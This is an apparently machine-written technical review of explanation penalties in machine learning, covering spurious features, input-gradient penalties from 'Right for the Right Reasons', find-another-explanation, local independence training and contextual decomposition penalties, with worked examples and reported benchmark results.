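# Right for the right reasons: penalising a model's explanations during training so that it ignores spurious features

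## Spurious features and input gradients: the background up to 2016

Explanation penalties are used to train machine-learning models to reach the right answer from relevant evidence. A model that classifies photographs or patient records learns from examples with known answers. It can score well by relying on anything that accompanies those answers, including things that will no longer accompany them once the model is in use. As the model learns to predict correctly, an explanation penalty also discourages it from depending on parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. The method dates from 2017, but the problem and most of the method's components are older.

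### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other patients.

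The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but could not inspect them to check. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the pattern was in a single visible weight that anyone could change. The team knew several ways to repair a neural network for that one fault, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues found such patterns when they fitted a newer, readable model to 14,199 of the patients, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk.

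The usual check on a model, measuring its accuracy on data held out from training, could not have caught this error. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352 from the same dataset. The asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so rating them low-risk improved a model's accuracy. The error would have surfaced only in use, when asthmatics were sent home on the basis of the model's predictions and no longer received the care that had lowered their risk.

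Whether the rule is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2017) points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule would be useful to an insurer, who wants to forecast deaths under the care that patients actually get. A *spurious feature* is therefore a part of the input that predicts the label (the right answer) in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. A *core feature* is relevant to the label in all the conditions of interest. Relying on a spurious feature is a *shortcut*, and a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on is a *distribution shift*.

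Average accuracy can hide a shortcut even when the test data contain exceptions to it. Suppose the background of a photograph matches the label in 95% of images. A model that uses only the background scores 95% overall but gets every remaining image wrong. Researchers therefore often report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, which here is zero. Someone has to know which subgroups to check, and in the pneumonia project nobody did until the rule turned up.

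### Why training settles on the easier feature

Labelled examples often don't determine which rule is right. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) retells a parable about a father who stands on a motorway bridge with his son and calls out whenever a sports car passes. The boy soon says he has understood and points at an old red Beetle. All the sports cars had been red, so his rule that red cars are sports cars fitted everything he had seen.

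When two rules both fit the data, neural networks tend towards the simpler one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a small case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they agree, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone carries any information about the label, so a model has to combine them. The third number, the spurious feature, equals the label in all but a fraction $q$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to lower the error on a small batch of examples.

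The network's output starts close to zero, and the weights on the third number grow from almost the first step because that number correlates directly with the label. The weights for the XOR pair grow at a similar proportional rate, but each set of weights also receives a constant push, and the push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. The network soon predicts from the third number alone. It then classifies most examples correctly and with growing confidence, so those examples contribute less and less to further updates, and the XOR weights nearly stop growing. As $d$ increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples where the third number matches the label and to zero on the exceptions. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature.

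The proof covers only an extreme correlation, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. With a fixed share, simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the network can learn XOR later in training, in separate neurons, while keeping the spurious feature. Learning XOR takes longer when exceptions are rarer. In a simplified one-neuron version, the XOR weight grows at the rate $2q(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, where $q$ is the share of exceptions. This rate is about 0.40 for $q = 0.1$ and about 0.09 for $q = 0.01$. The setting is much simpler than classifying photographs, but it supplies a mechanism by which a shortcut prevents the core feature from forming. In that case, removing the shortcut after training would leave the model with little else to use for prediction.

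### Explaining single predictions

A model can be accurate while relying on a shortcut, so researchers looked for ways to see which features a model had used. An *attribution* scores each part of an input by its importance to one prediction. The simplest is the *input gradient*, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input value, which measures how strongly a tiny change in that value would affect the output.

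A model with two inputs, a core feature $x_1$ and a spurious feature $x_2$, might output the probability $p=\sigma(x_1+3x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Its input gradient is $p(1-p)$ times $(1, 3)$. At $(0,0)$ the probability is 0.5 and the gradient is $(0.25, 0.75)$, so a small change in the spurious feature moves the prediction three times as far as the same change in the core feature. At $(2,2)$ the probability is 0.9997 and the gradient is only about $(0.0003, 0.001)$, although the weights on the two features are the same. For an image, the gradient has one value per colour channel of each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them.

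Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, acknowledge that gradients can be too small to be informative when a model is confident. A gradient also describes the model's behaviour only very close to one input. If a model's output is constant until $x_2$ passes 1 and rises from there, the gradient at $x_2=0.5$ is zero, even though raising $x_2$ above 1 would change the prediction.

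LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes larger changes to the input and needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. They remove random subsets of the parts, record the model's output each time, and fit a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The explanation consists of the linear model's weights for a handful of parts. One of their classifiers separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94.0% held-out accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the post headers and occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy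 fell to 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant choosing the model that did worse on the web pages. LIME is slow, taking around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) needs much less computation, but works only for convolutional networks, the kind then dominant in image recognition. The late layers of such a network hold a stack of coarse grids, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every cell of these grids and averaged it over each grid to get the grid's weight. They then added up the weighted grids and kept only the positive values, which gave a heat map of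 the regions that raised the score, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used. When they applied the method to a classifier trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, the heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training pictures came from an image search, and 78% of the doctors in them were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

People looking at such pictures can confuse faithfulness with plausibility. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model actually uses, and *plausible* if it agrees with what a person thinks should matter. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful but implausible, while one that highlighted the animal would be more plausible but would misrepresent the model. Of 27 graduate students who saw the classifier's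 predictions, 10 trusted it before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

Faithfulness is harder to establish than plausibility, because it requires an independent measure of what the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues built models that relied on at most ten known features per prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image, measured how much the class score changed, and compared the results with their heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, which was higher than for the rival methods they tested but still weak. If explanations are not faithful, training a model until they look right may leave it still using the snow.

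### Two forerunners

The mathematical half of the later method comes from Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*. They reasoned that small changes to an input should not change a network's output, and they built this preference into training. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, give the formula in modern notation. With $L$ for the ordinary prediction error, or loss, training minimises

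$$L+\lambda\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes a network's gradients. Here the quantity to minimise already contains a gradient, so training has to differentiate a second time, hence the name *double backpropagation*. Drucker and Le Cun reported significantly better results on test data across several network designs.

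Their penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, which behaves differently from the gradient of the output. In the example above, with a true label of 1, the loss gradient is $(p-1)$ times $(1,3)$. Its squared length is 2.5 at $(0,0)$ and close to zero once the model confidently predicts the correct label. The penalty also applies equally to every input feature, so it penalises sensitivity to the core feature as well as the spurious one. TangentProp, a variant from 1991, constrained the derivative only in chosen directions, such as the change that a slight rotation makes to an image. Those directions came from known symmetries of the task, not from anyone's judgement about a particular image.

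Varga and colleagues also object that a network could satisfy any penalty of this type at the training points alone and still change sharply between them. Gradient descent did not find such solutions in their experiments, which is encouraging but does not guarantee that it never will.

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, using human reasons for the labels as well as the labels themselves. An annotator highlighted the phrases that justified each label, between eight and nine per review on average. For each highlighted phrase, or *rationale*, the researchers made a copy of the review without it. They required the classifier, a linear support vector machine, to be more confident about the original than about the copy by a set margin, with some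 tolerance for violations. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, or to 91.7% when only half of the reviews had rationales. Three of the four annotators they timed took roughly twice as long to mark both rationales and labels as to mark labels alone.

The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain shows better learning from limited data but does not test resistance to distribution shift. Two other findings matter for turning human markings into constraints. Annotators often disagreed about the reasons, with between 40% and 80% of one person's rationales overlapping with another's, depending on the pair. Also, a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed, so the unmarked text held plenty of usable evidence. Zaidan and colleagues also saw that their technique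 would be hard to apply to images, because removing the crossing of the lines that distinguishes an 8 from a 0 means painting those pixels some colour, and the new colour is itself a feature.

### What was missing in 2016

By 2016, an explanation could expose a shortcut, but correcting it meant changing the data or removing features. Selvaraju and colleagues corrected their doctor-and-nurse classifier by adding pictures of female doctors and male nurses, which raised its accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82% to 90%. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to mark irrelevant words in LIME's explanations, then retrained the newsgroup classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took about eleven minutes per classifier, it did much better on the web pages. The first method works only if new data exist, and the second only if the spurious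 feature can be deleted from every input at once, as a word can. A patch of snow that sits in a different place in each photograph cannot be removed this way.

None of these tools used objections to a network's explanations to train the network, so they "cannot correct the problems they reveal", as Ross and colleagues put it. Double backpropagation could change a network's input gradients, but it did not use information about which inputs should not matter. Annotator rationales provided this information, but Zaidan and colleagues used them without examining the classifier's own explanations. In 2017 Ross and colleagues combined the two ideas by penalising input gradients only where a person had marked the input as irrelevant.

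## The gradient penalty of 2017

The method of Ross and colleagues adds one term to the loss that a classifier minimises. Someone first supplies an *annotation mask*, a table of ones and zeros in which $A_{nd}=1$ means that input value $d$ should not matter for training example $n$. The mask can differ from one example to the next, and an example that nobody has annotated has zeros throughout. Training then minimises

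$$\sum_{n}\sum_{k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^{2}+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error, which grows when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_i$. The middle term is the gradient penalty, which sums the squares of the input gradient entries inside the mask over all examples. If the mask is all zeros, this term disappears, leaving ordinary training, and if it is all ones, the method is close to double backpropagation.

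### Why the penalty has this form

Ross and colleagues penalised gradients for irrelevant inputs, which should be zero, rather than requiring large gradients for relevant ones. They decided against the latter because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant input's gradient should be. Even in a good model, it should often be small, because the example lies far from the decision boundary.

They also considered deleting the marked inputs, but people make mistakes when they mark inputs, and a soft penalty lets the data outweigh an incorrect mark. A single list of forbidden inputs for the whole dataset would not work either, since many features matter in some examples and not in others.

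A two-class logistic model, where $p=\sigma(w\cdot x)$, illustrates why the penalty uses log probabilities. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)w$, which is close to zero once the model is confident. The gradient of $\log p+\log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)w$, which approaches $w$ or $-w$ as the model becomes confident. For the earlier example $p=\sigma(x_1+3x_2)$ at the point $(2,2)$, the squared gradient with respect to the spurious feature is about one millionth for $p$ and about 9 for the summed log version. A penalty on the probability gradient would therefore let a model keep a large weight on the spurious feature with almost no penalty, provided it was confident on its training examples. The gradient of the log version is zero at $p=0.5$ whatever the weights are, but the cross-entropy pushes training examples away from that point.

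Ross and colleagues found experimentally that log probabilities worked best, and that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. They suspected that the predicted class gave less stable results because it changes abruptly at the decision boundary.

The penalty contains a gradient, so training needs second derivatives, as in double backpropagation. These add computation to each step, but input gradients are very quick to compute. On a laptop, explaining one prediction about a handwritten digit took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with an input gradient. Only the input gradient is fast enough for a method that must explain its training examples again at every pass.

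### A worked example

A linear model with two inputs shows what the penalty does to the weights. Let the quantity to predict, $y$, have variance 1. The core feature is $x_1=y+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 0.25. The spurious feature $x_2$ equals $y$ exactly in training, but in the test data it is independent of $y$, with the same variance. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, so its input gradient is simply $(w_1,w_2)$. With squared error and a penalty of strength $L$ on the spurious feature, training minimises

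$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+0.25\,w_1^2+L\,w_2^2 .$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $0.25\,w_1=L\,w_2=1-w_1-w_2$, from which the weights follow. The test error is $(1-w_1)^2+0.25\,w_1^2+w_2^2$.

| $L$ | $w_1$ (core) | $w_2$ (spurious) | Error under training conditions | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Without the penalty, the model gives the core feature no weight because the spurious one is free of noise. Its test error is 2.0, twice the error from always predicting zero. A penalty of strength 1 removes most of the excess error. At strength 10, the error is within 0.001 of 0.20, the lowest any linear model can reach from $x_1$ alone.

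The improvement depends on the mask. When the mask is all ones, the penalty falls equally on both weights. The test error at strength 1 is then 0.66, and no other strength does noticeably better. The penalty shrinks both weights, but the spurious feature still has a larger weight than the core one.

The example favours the method in one respect, because a linear model has the same gradient at every input. A constraint on the gradient at the training points therefore holds everywhere, which is not true of a neural network.

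The fourth column shows why the strength of the penalty is hard to choose. Developers normally try several strengths and keep the one with the lowest error on a validation set held out from the training data. If the validation set contains the same shortcut, the best strength by that measure is zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty have roughly equal magnitudes. In their own check, test accuracy peaked there, and a strength ten times too high or too low made little difference. At much higher strengths, the cross-entropy became negligible and the model did no better than guessing. The rule requires no data from the new conditions, but the evidence for it came from a test set without the shortcut, so a developer who has only confounded data can't repeat the check.

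### Three datasets with known shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data with a known shortcut. They used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and set $\lambda_1=1000$ in most experiments. They made the masks from their knowledge of the data, so these contained no mistakes.

The Toy Color dataset contains 5-by-5-pixel images in four possible colours. In the first class, the four corner pixels all match and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differ. In the second class, neither condition holds. Either rule classifies every image correctly, but ordinary training produced a network that used the corner rule every time, whatever the starting weights. When the researchers penalised gradients in the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule. The switch required corner masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty images were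 enough if every training batch included them, whereas a random batch of 256 would on average have contained fewer than one of the fifty. Over a wide range of intermediate penalty strengths and mask counts, the network used a mixture of both rules.

Both rules always give the right answer here, so accuracy cannot show which one the network has learned. The researchers instead counted how many of the largest input gradients fell in the corners and how many in the top row, so they measured success with the same quantity they had penalised. The other two experiments avoid this circularity by using test data in which the shortcut no longer works.

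Iris-Cancer joins two standard tables. Each of its 100 rows has 4 measurements of an iris flower and 30 of a breast tumour, and both sets of measurements predict the label. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 92%, which fell to 81% without the flower measurements in the test rows. Networks trained with a penalty on the four flower columns did almost equally well with and without them. The dataset also tested the faithfulness of explanations. The drop in accuracy showed that the ordinary network relied on the flower columns. The input gradients reflected this, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

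Decoy MNIST became a standard benchmark for later explanation penalties. MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which the network reached 96% test accuracy. The decoy version adds a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training set, the square's brightness is $255-25y$, where $y$ is the digit. In the test set, the brightness is random. Researchers call such a dataset, with a planted spurious feature that changes at test time, a *decoy dataset*. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the gradient penalty applied to masks marking the squares, test accuracy returned to the 96% baseline.

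The 55% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the network had learned a good deal about the digits as well as the decoy. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the decoy rule not being especially simple and partly to the digits not being especially hard to recognise. The result is less informative about cases where the shortcut has prevented the network from learning the core feature at all.

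In both decoy experiments, someone who knew which features were misleading could simply remove them. They could delete the four misleading columns in one experiment and, in the other, blank out all four image corners, where the squares sit and digits hardly ever reach. The experiments show that the penalty can make a network stop using a known shortcut and rely on the core feature instead. They do not test cases that would justify a soft penalty over deletion, such as masks with errors or a spurious feature that overlaps with the core one.

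Masks can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. On Toy Color, a network with a penalty on every pixel except the corners reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. Penalising the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can all match in only 4. Forbidding an easy shortcut may therefore mean that the network needs more data to learn a harder rule.

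### Finding another explanation

Often nobody knows what to mask, so Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called *find-another-explanation*, which derives the masks from the models themselves. It first trains a model normally. For each training example, it then marks the input values whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one, typically 2–5% of the values. It trains a second model with a penalty on the marked values, adds that model's largest gradients to the mask, trains a third, and so on, until accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. An expert examines the models and picks the one with the best reasons.

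On Toy Color, the second model learned the top-row rule without any human annotation. No rule was left for a third model to learn, and its explanations were noise. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the baseline accuracy. The cut-off happened to suit this dataset, since 2–5% of a 784-pixel image is 16 to 39 pixels and the grey square covers 16. On Iris-Cancer, later models scored lower than the first on the training data but higher on the test data.

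The procedure was also unstable. When the penalty on Decoy MNIST was a few orders of magnitude too strong, the results became erratic, and by the last round some models had gone back to using the grey squares. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high while test accuracy fluctuated between rounds. The user cannot tell from the training data which round to keep.

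A deeper problem is that the growing mask can fill up before the models have found every rule. The 2017 paper treats the end of the process as a sign that the models have covered every possible rule, but Ross weakened this to "may have" in the 2018 thesis, because the procedure fails on a simple dataset. Suppose both inputs are positive in one class and negative in the other. Either input alone is enough to classify every example, so there are two different rules to find. But the first network draws a diagonal boundary that uses both inputs, and both have large gradients everywhere. The mask is therefore full after one round, and from then on the penalty discourages all gradients equally.

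Networks trained with such a uniform penalty are not diverse, but Ross found that they resisted adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, better than undefended networks did. An attacker who tried to fool them directly had to make changes that sometimes fooled people too. In a pilot study with 11 people, 16.4% of the digits altered to deceive the penalised network also looked to a person like the wrong digit, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. Ross wanted to conclude that the penalised networks were right for better reasons, but judged that this would take a larger and more rigorous study.

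### Training several models together

The remedy for the full mask is to train the models at the same time and penalise them for resembling each other. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, call this *local independence training*. For models $f_1,\dots,f_M$ it minimises the sum of their prediction errors plus

$$\lambda\sum_{a<b}\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_a(x),\nabla_x f_b(x)\big),$$

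averaged over the training examples. The cosine is zero when two gradients are at right angles. It also equals the correlation between the changes in the two models' outputs when someone adds a tiny amount of random noise to the input, so models with perpendicular gradients respond independently to small changes. They may share inputs, provided that they combine them differently.

With two models, this recovers the horizontal and vertical boundaries that find-another-explanation misses. In a larger test, any one of four rules could determine the label, and each rule used its own pair of the eight inputs. Logistic regression blended the rules, scoring 99% on the training data but between 49% and 75% on each rule separately. Four networks trained for local independence each came close to one of the true rules.

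Images are harder, because perpendicular gradients do not guarantee that two networks predict for different reasons. The networks can satisfy the penalty by using alternate pixels of the same object. They can also have very large gradients on pixels that never vary, which has no effect on their predictions. Ross and colleagues therefore advise first compressing each image into a few meaningful numbers, then penalising the gradients with respect to those numbers.

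The 2018 thesis contains a small demonstration of this remedy. The training images showed either small squares on dark backgrounds or large squares on light ones. An ordinary network used both cues and scored about 75% on each of two test sets, one where only size predicted the label and one where only background did. Ross then used direct supervision to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to store size and background in separate numbers. Two classifiers trained together on these numbers each learned a different cue, scoring nearly perfectly on one test set and at chance on the other. The direct supervision supplied part of the knowledge that masks would otherwise have provided.

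Compression that leaves the factors mixed may not help. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) analyses two ideal classifiers that rely on separate hidden factors, which are independent once the label is known. The average product of the classifiers' input gradients is generally not zero, so a penalty on aligned gradients can push training away from the pair it was meant to find.

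Local independence training improves prediction most when many different models fit the training data. In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) averaged the predictions of models trained this way on five standard datasets. The gains over networks that differed only in their starting weights were small when the data were split randomly into training and test sets. They then trained on the half of the data nearest the centre and tested on the outer half. The AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 on radar measurements, but by 0.01 or not at all on three of the other four datasets. In a separate test, all methods scored about 0.75 at predicting deaths in intensive care from over a million patient records. With only 1,000 records, local independence training scored 0.711, compared with 0.684 for networks that differed only in their starting weights.

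The same study shows what an expert can learn from comparing models. In ordinary networks, high blood creatinine somewhat lowered the predicted risk. This puzzled the two intensive-care clinicians the researchers consulted, because high creatinine indicates kidney failure. The networks were already using another marker of kidney trouble, blood urea nitrogen. When the researchers trained two models for local independence, high creatinine raised the predicted risk in one of them, as medically expected. The method took about 1.5 times as long as training the networks independently, and it behaved inconsistently in networks with some common types of unit, such as sigmoid units.

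### Choosing among the models

These methods exploit *underspecification*, the ambiguity that arises when many models fit the same data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found signs of it in every application it examined. Under stress tests, the models began to differ from one another instead of all getting worse by the same amount.

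Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, measured how much a gradient penalty can widen the range of models to choose from. Each training image was a collage of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph of an object. All four blocks predicted the label in training, but in each of four test sets only one still did. They trained 32 networks at a time and recorded the best accuracy that any of them achieved on each test set, where guessing gives 50%.

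| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks, uniform gradient penalty | 98.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 32 networks, penalty on aligned gradients | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Network trained with only that block predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Only the penalty on aligned gradients produced networks that used the harder blocks. Starting from different random weights did not, and neither did a uniform penalty, which agrees with the linear example above. The advantage was much smaller on real photographs. Teney and colleagues trained networks to recognise activities such as climbing, then tested them on the same activities in unfamiliar surroundings. The penalty on aligned gradients improved the best of 64 networks from 64.9% to 67.1%, but a uniform penalty reached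 67.0%.

These figures are for the best network in each collection, which the researchers identified using the test labels. A user would need other information to choose a network, such as a few labelled examples from the new conditions or the judgement of an expert who inspects the gradients. Teney and colleagues regard this as unavoidable. The activity photographs, with the same labels, could equally be used to train a model to recognise places, and nothing in them shows which task is intended. With a diverse set of models, people apply their knowledge later, when they choose a model, instead of when they annotate examples. That probably takes less effort, but it works only if the collection contains a good model, which the method does not guarantee.

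Later methods dropped input gradients and instead trained models to disagree in their predictions on extra, unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that these methods outperform the gradient versions by a large margin when the shortcut matches the label almost perfectly. However, their success depends on how often the shortcut and the core feature conflict in the unlabelled data. D-BAT trains a second model to contradict the first on every unlabelled example, which leads to the core feature if the two features always conflict. If they conflict only half of the time, a model that always contradicts the shortcut has merely learned the shortcut in reverse. DivDis, which trains models to make statistically independent predictions, works best in that half-and-half case. Each method lost up to 30 percentage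 points of accuracy outside the conditions that suit it. Benoit and colleagues also found no meaningful benefit from training more than two models.

Other researchers also trained models one after another, as in find-another-explanation, but blocked what earlier models had used instead of penalising it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) removes the directions the first model relies on from the inputs, then trains a second model on what remains. The resulting pairs were more diverse than independently trained ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats a similar step over several rounds, keeping the weights away from directions that earlier networks used. This uncovered further features in a case where networks had an extreme preference for the simplest one.

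Penalties on aligned gradients are still used for a related purpose. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that keep adjusting to unlabelled data after deployment by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs of one existing method, identical except for the random seed, ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The researchers adapted several copies of the model together and combined their predictions. Discouraging aligned input gradients had the strongest stabilising effect of the methods they tried for keeping the copies different.

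### Limits of input gradients

Ross and colleagues state several limits of the original penalty. Input gradients are hard to interpret when single input values mean nothing to a person, as with pixels or the numbers that encode a word, and masks are also hard to specify in those cases. A person can easily mark a grey square in a corner, but a misleading texture or lighting that affects the whole picture has no set of pixels to mark as irrelevant.

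Gradients can also be zero far from the decision boundary, so they show what is important in an image less well than some other explanations do. In one Decoy MNIST image, LIME marked the body of the digit as important, because it removes whole chunks of the picture at a time. The input gradient mostly showed where extra strokes would turn the digit into a different one. Ross and colleagues call input gradients "first-order explanations" because they leave out how the model curves away from the input.

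When Ross made a uniform gradient penalty much larger than the cross-entropy on a simple two-dimensional problem, the network learned to set its gradients to zero in certain regions, usually near the edges of the training data. Penalising second derivatives, which measure curvature, avoided this and gave wider and flatter boundaries. Using exact second derivatives multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of input values, which is over 150,000 for a typical ImageNet photograph.

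## Penalising other kinds of explanation, 2018 to 2021

Input gradients have one value per pixel and describe a model's behaviour only very close to one input, and penalising them requires second derivatives. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups still corrected models through their explanations but changed the type of explanation, the form of the human feedback, or both.

### Scores for groups of inputs

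A spurious feature can occupy the same pixels as the core feature. If every 3 in a training set is red, for example, the digit's colour is spurious and its shape is core, so a mask over its pixels would rule out both. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem with *contextual decomposition explanation penalization* (CDEP). CDEP uses contextual decomposition, an existing explanation method that can score any group of inputs, such as a patch of an image or a phrase in a sentence.

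The method splits the network's class scores $g(x)$, the values just before the final conversion to probabilities, into two parts:

$$g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x).$$

Here $\beta$ is the part due to the chosen group and $\gamma$ is the rest. The split starts at the input and continues through each layer in turn. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, set out the rules for common layers. Where a layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$ (the bias), each part goes through the weights separately and takes a share of the bias in proportion to its size:

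$$\beta_i=u+\frac{|u|}{|u|+|v|}\,b,\qquad\text{where } u=W\beta_{i-1}\ \text{ and }\ v=W\gamma_{i-1}.$$

The rule for $\gamma_i$ is the same with $u$ and $v$ exchanged. A ReLU is a unit that replaces negative values with zero. At a ReLU, $\beta_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$, and $\gamma_i$ is the unit's actual output minus $\beta_i$.

Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+3x_2-1)$, where $x_2$ is the spurious feature and both inputs equal 1. The spurious feature contributes 3 and the core feature contributes 1, so three quarters of the bias, or $-0.75$, goes to the spurious feature. Its score is $3-0.75=2.25$. The unit's output is 3, so the core feature's score is the remaining 0.75.

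A group's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores. For example, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ detects an edge where pixel $a$ is brighter than its neighbour $b$. If both pixels equal 1, there is no edge and the output is 0. Pixel $a$ alone scores 1 and $b$ alone scores 0, but the pair scores 0. The method can therefore treat a shape differently from the pixels that form it.

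CDEP adds these scores to the usual loss:

$$\sum_i\sum_c -y_{i,c}\log f(x_i)_c\;+\;\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\|\beta(x_{i,S})-t_{i,S}\big\|_1 .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy over examples $i$ and classes $c$. The second adds up the absolute differences between the scores and a target $t$ for every annotated group $S$, where the target is zero if the group should not matter.

CDEP computes its scores in a forward pass through the network, so training needs only first derivatives. A gradient penalty also has to store gradients for every layer, which Rieger and colleagues estimate more than doubles the memory needed. They estimate that CDEP adds only a small constant amount, but in their own measurements on Decoy MNIST it was slower and used more memory than the gradient penalty. One pass through the data took 4.7 seconds with ordinary training, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 17.1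 with CDEP. Peak memory was 0.027, 0.046 and 0.068 gigabytes respectively. CDEP has the advantage when developers retrain only the last layers of a large pre-trained network, because it then needs no gradients for the frozen layers, whereas an input gradient has to pass through all of them.

Rieger and colleagues tested their penalty on ColorMNIST, in which each digit has its own colour in the training set and the colours are inverted in the test set. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because the colours now matched the wrong digits. They then penalised the explanation's scores for single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, sampling the pixels from places where digits usually appear. This raised accuracy to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Expected gradients, another successor to the gradient penalty, reached 10.0%, but only when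 the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image.

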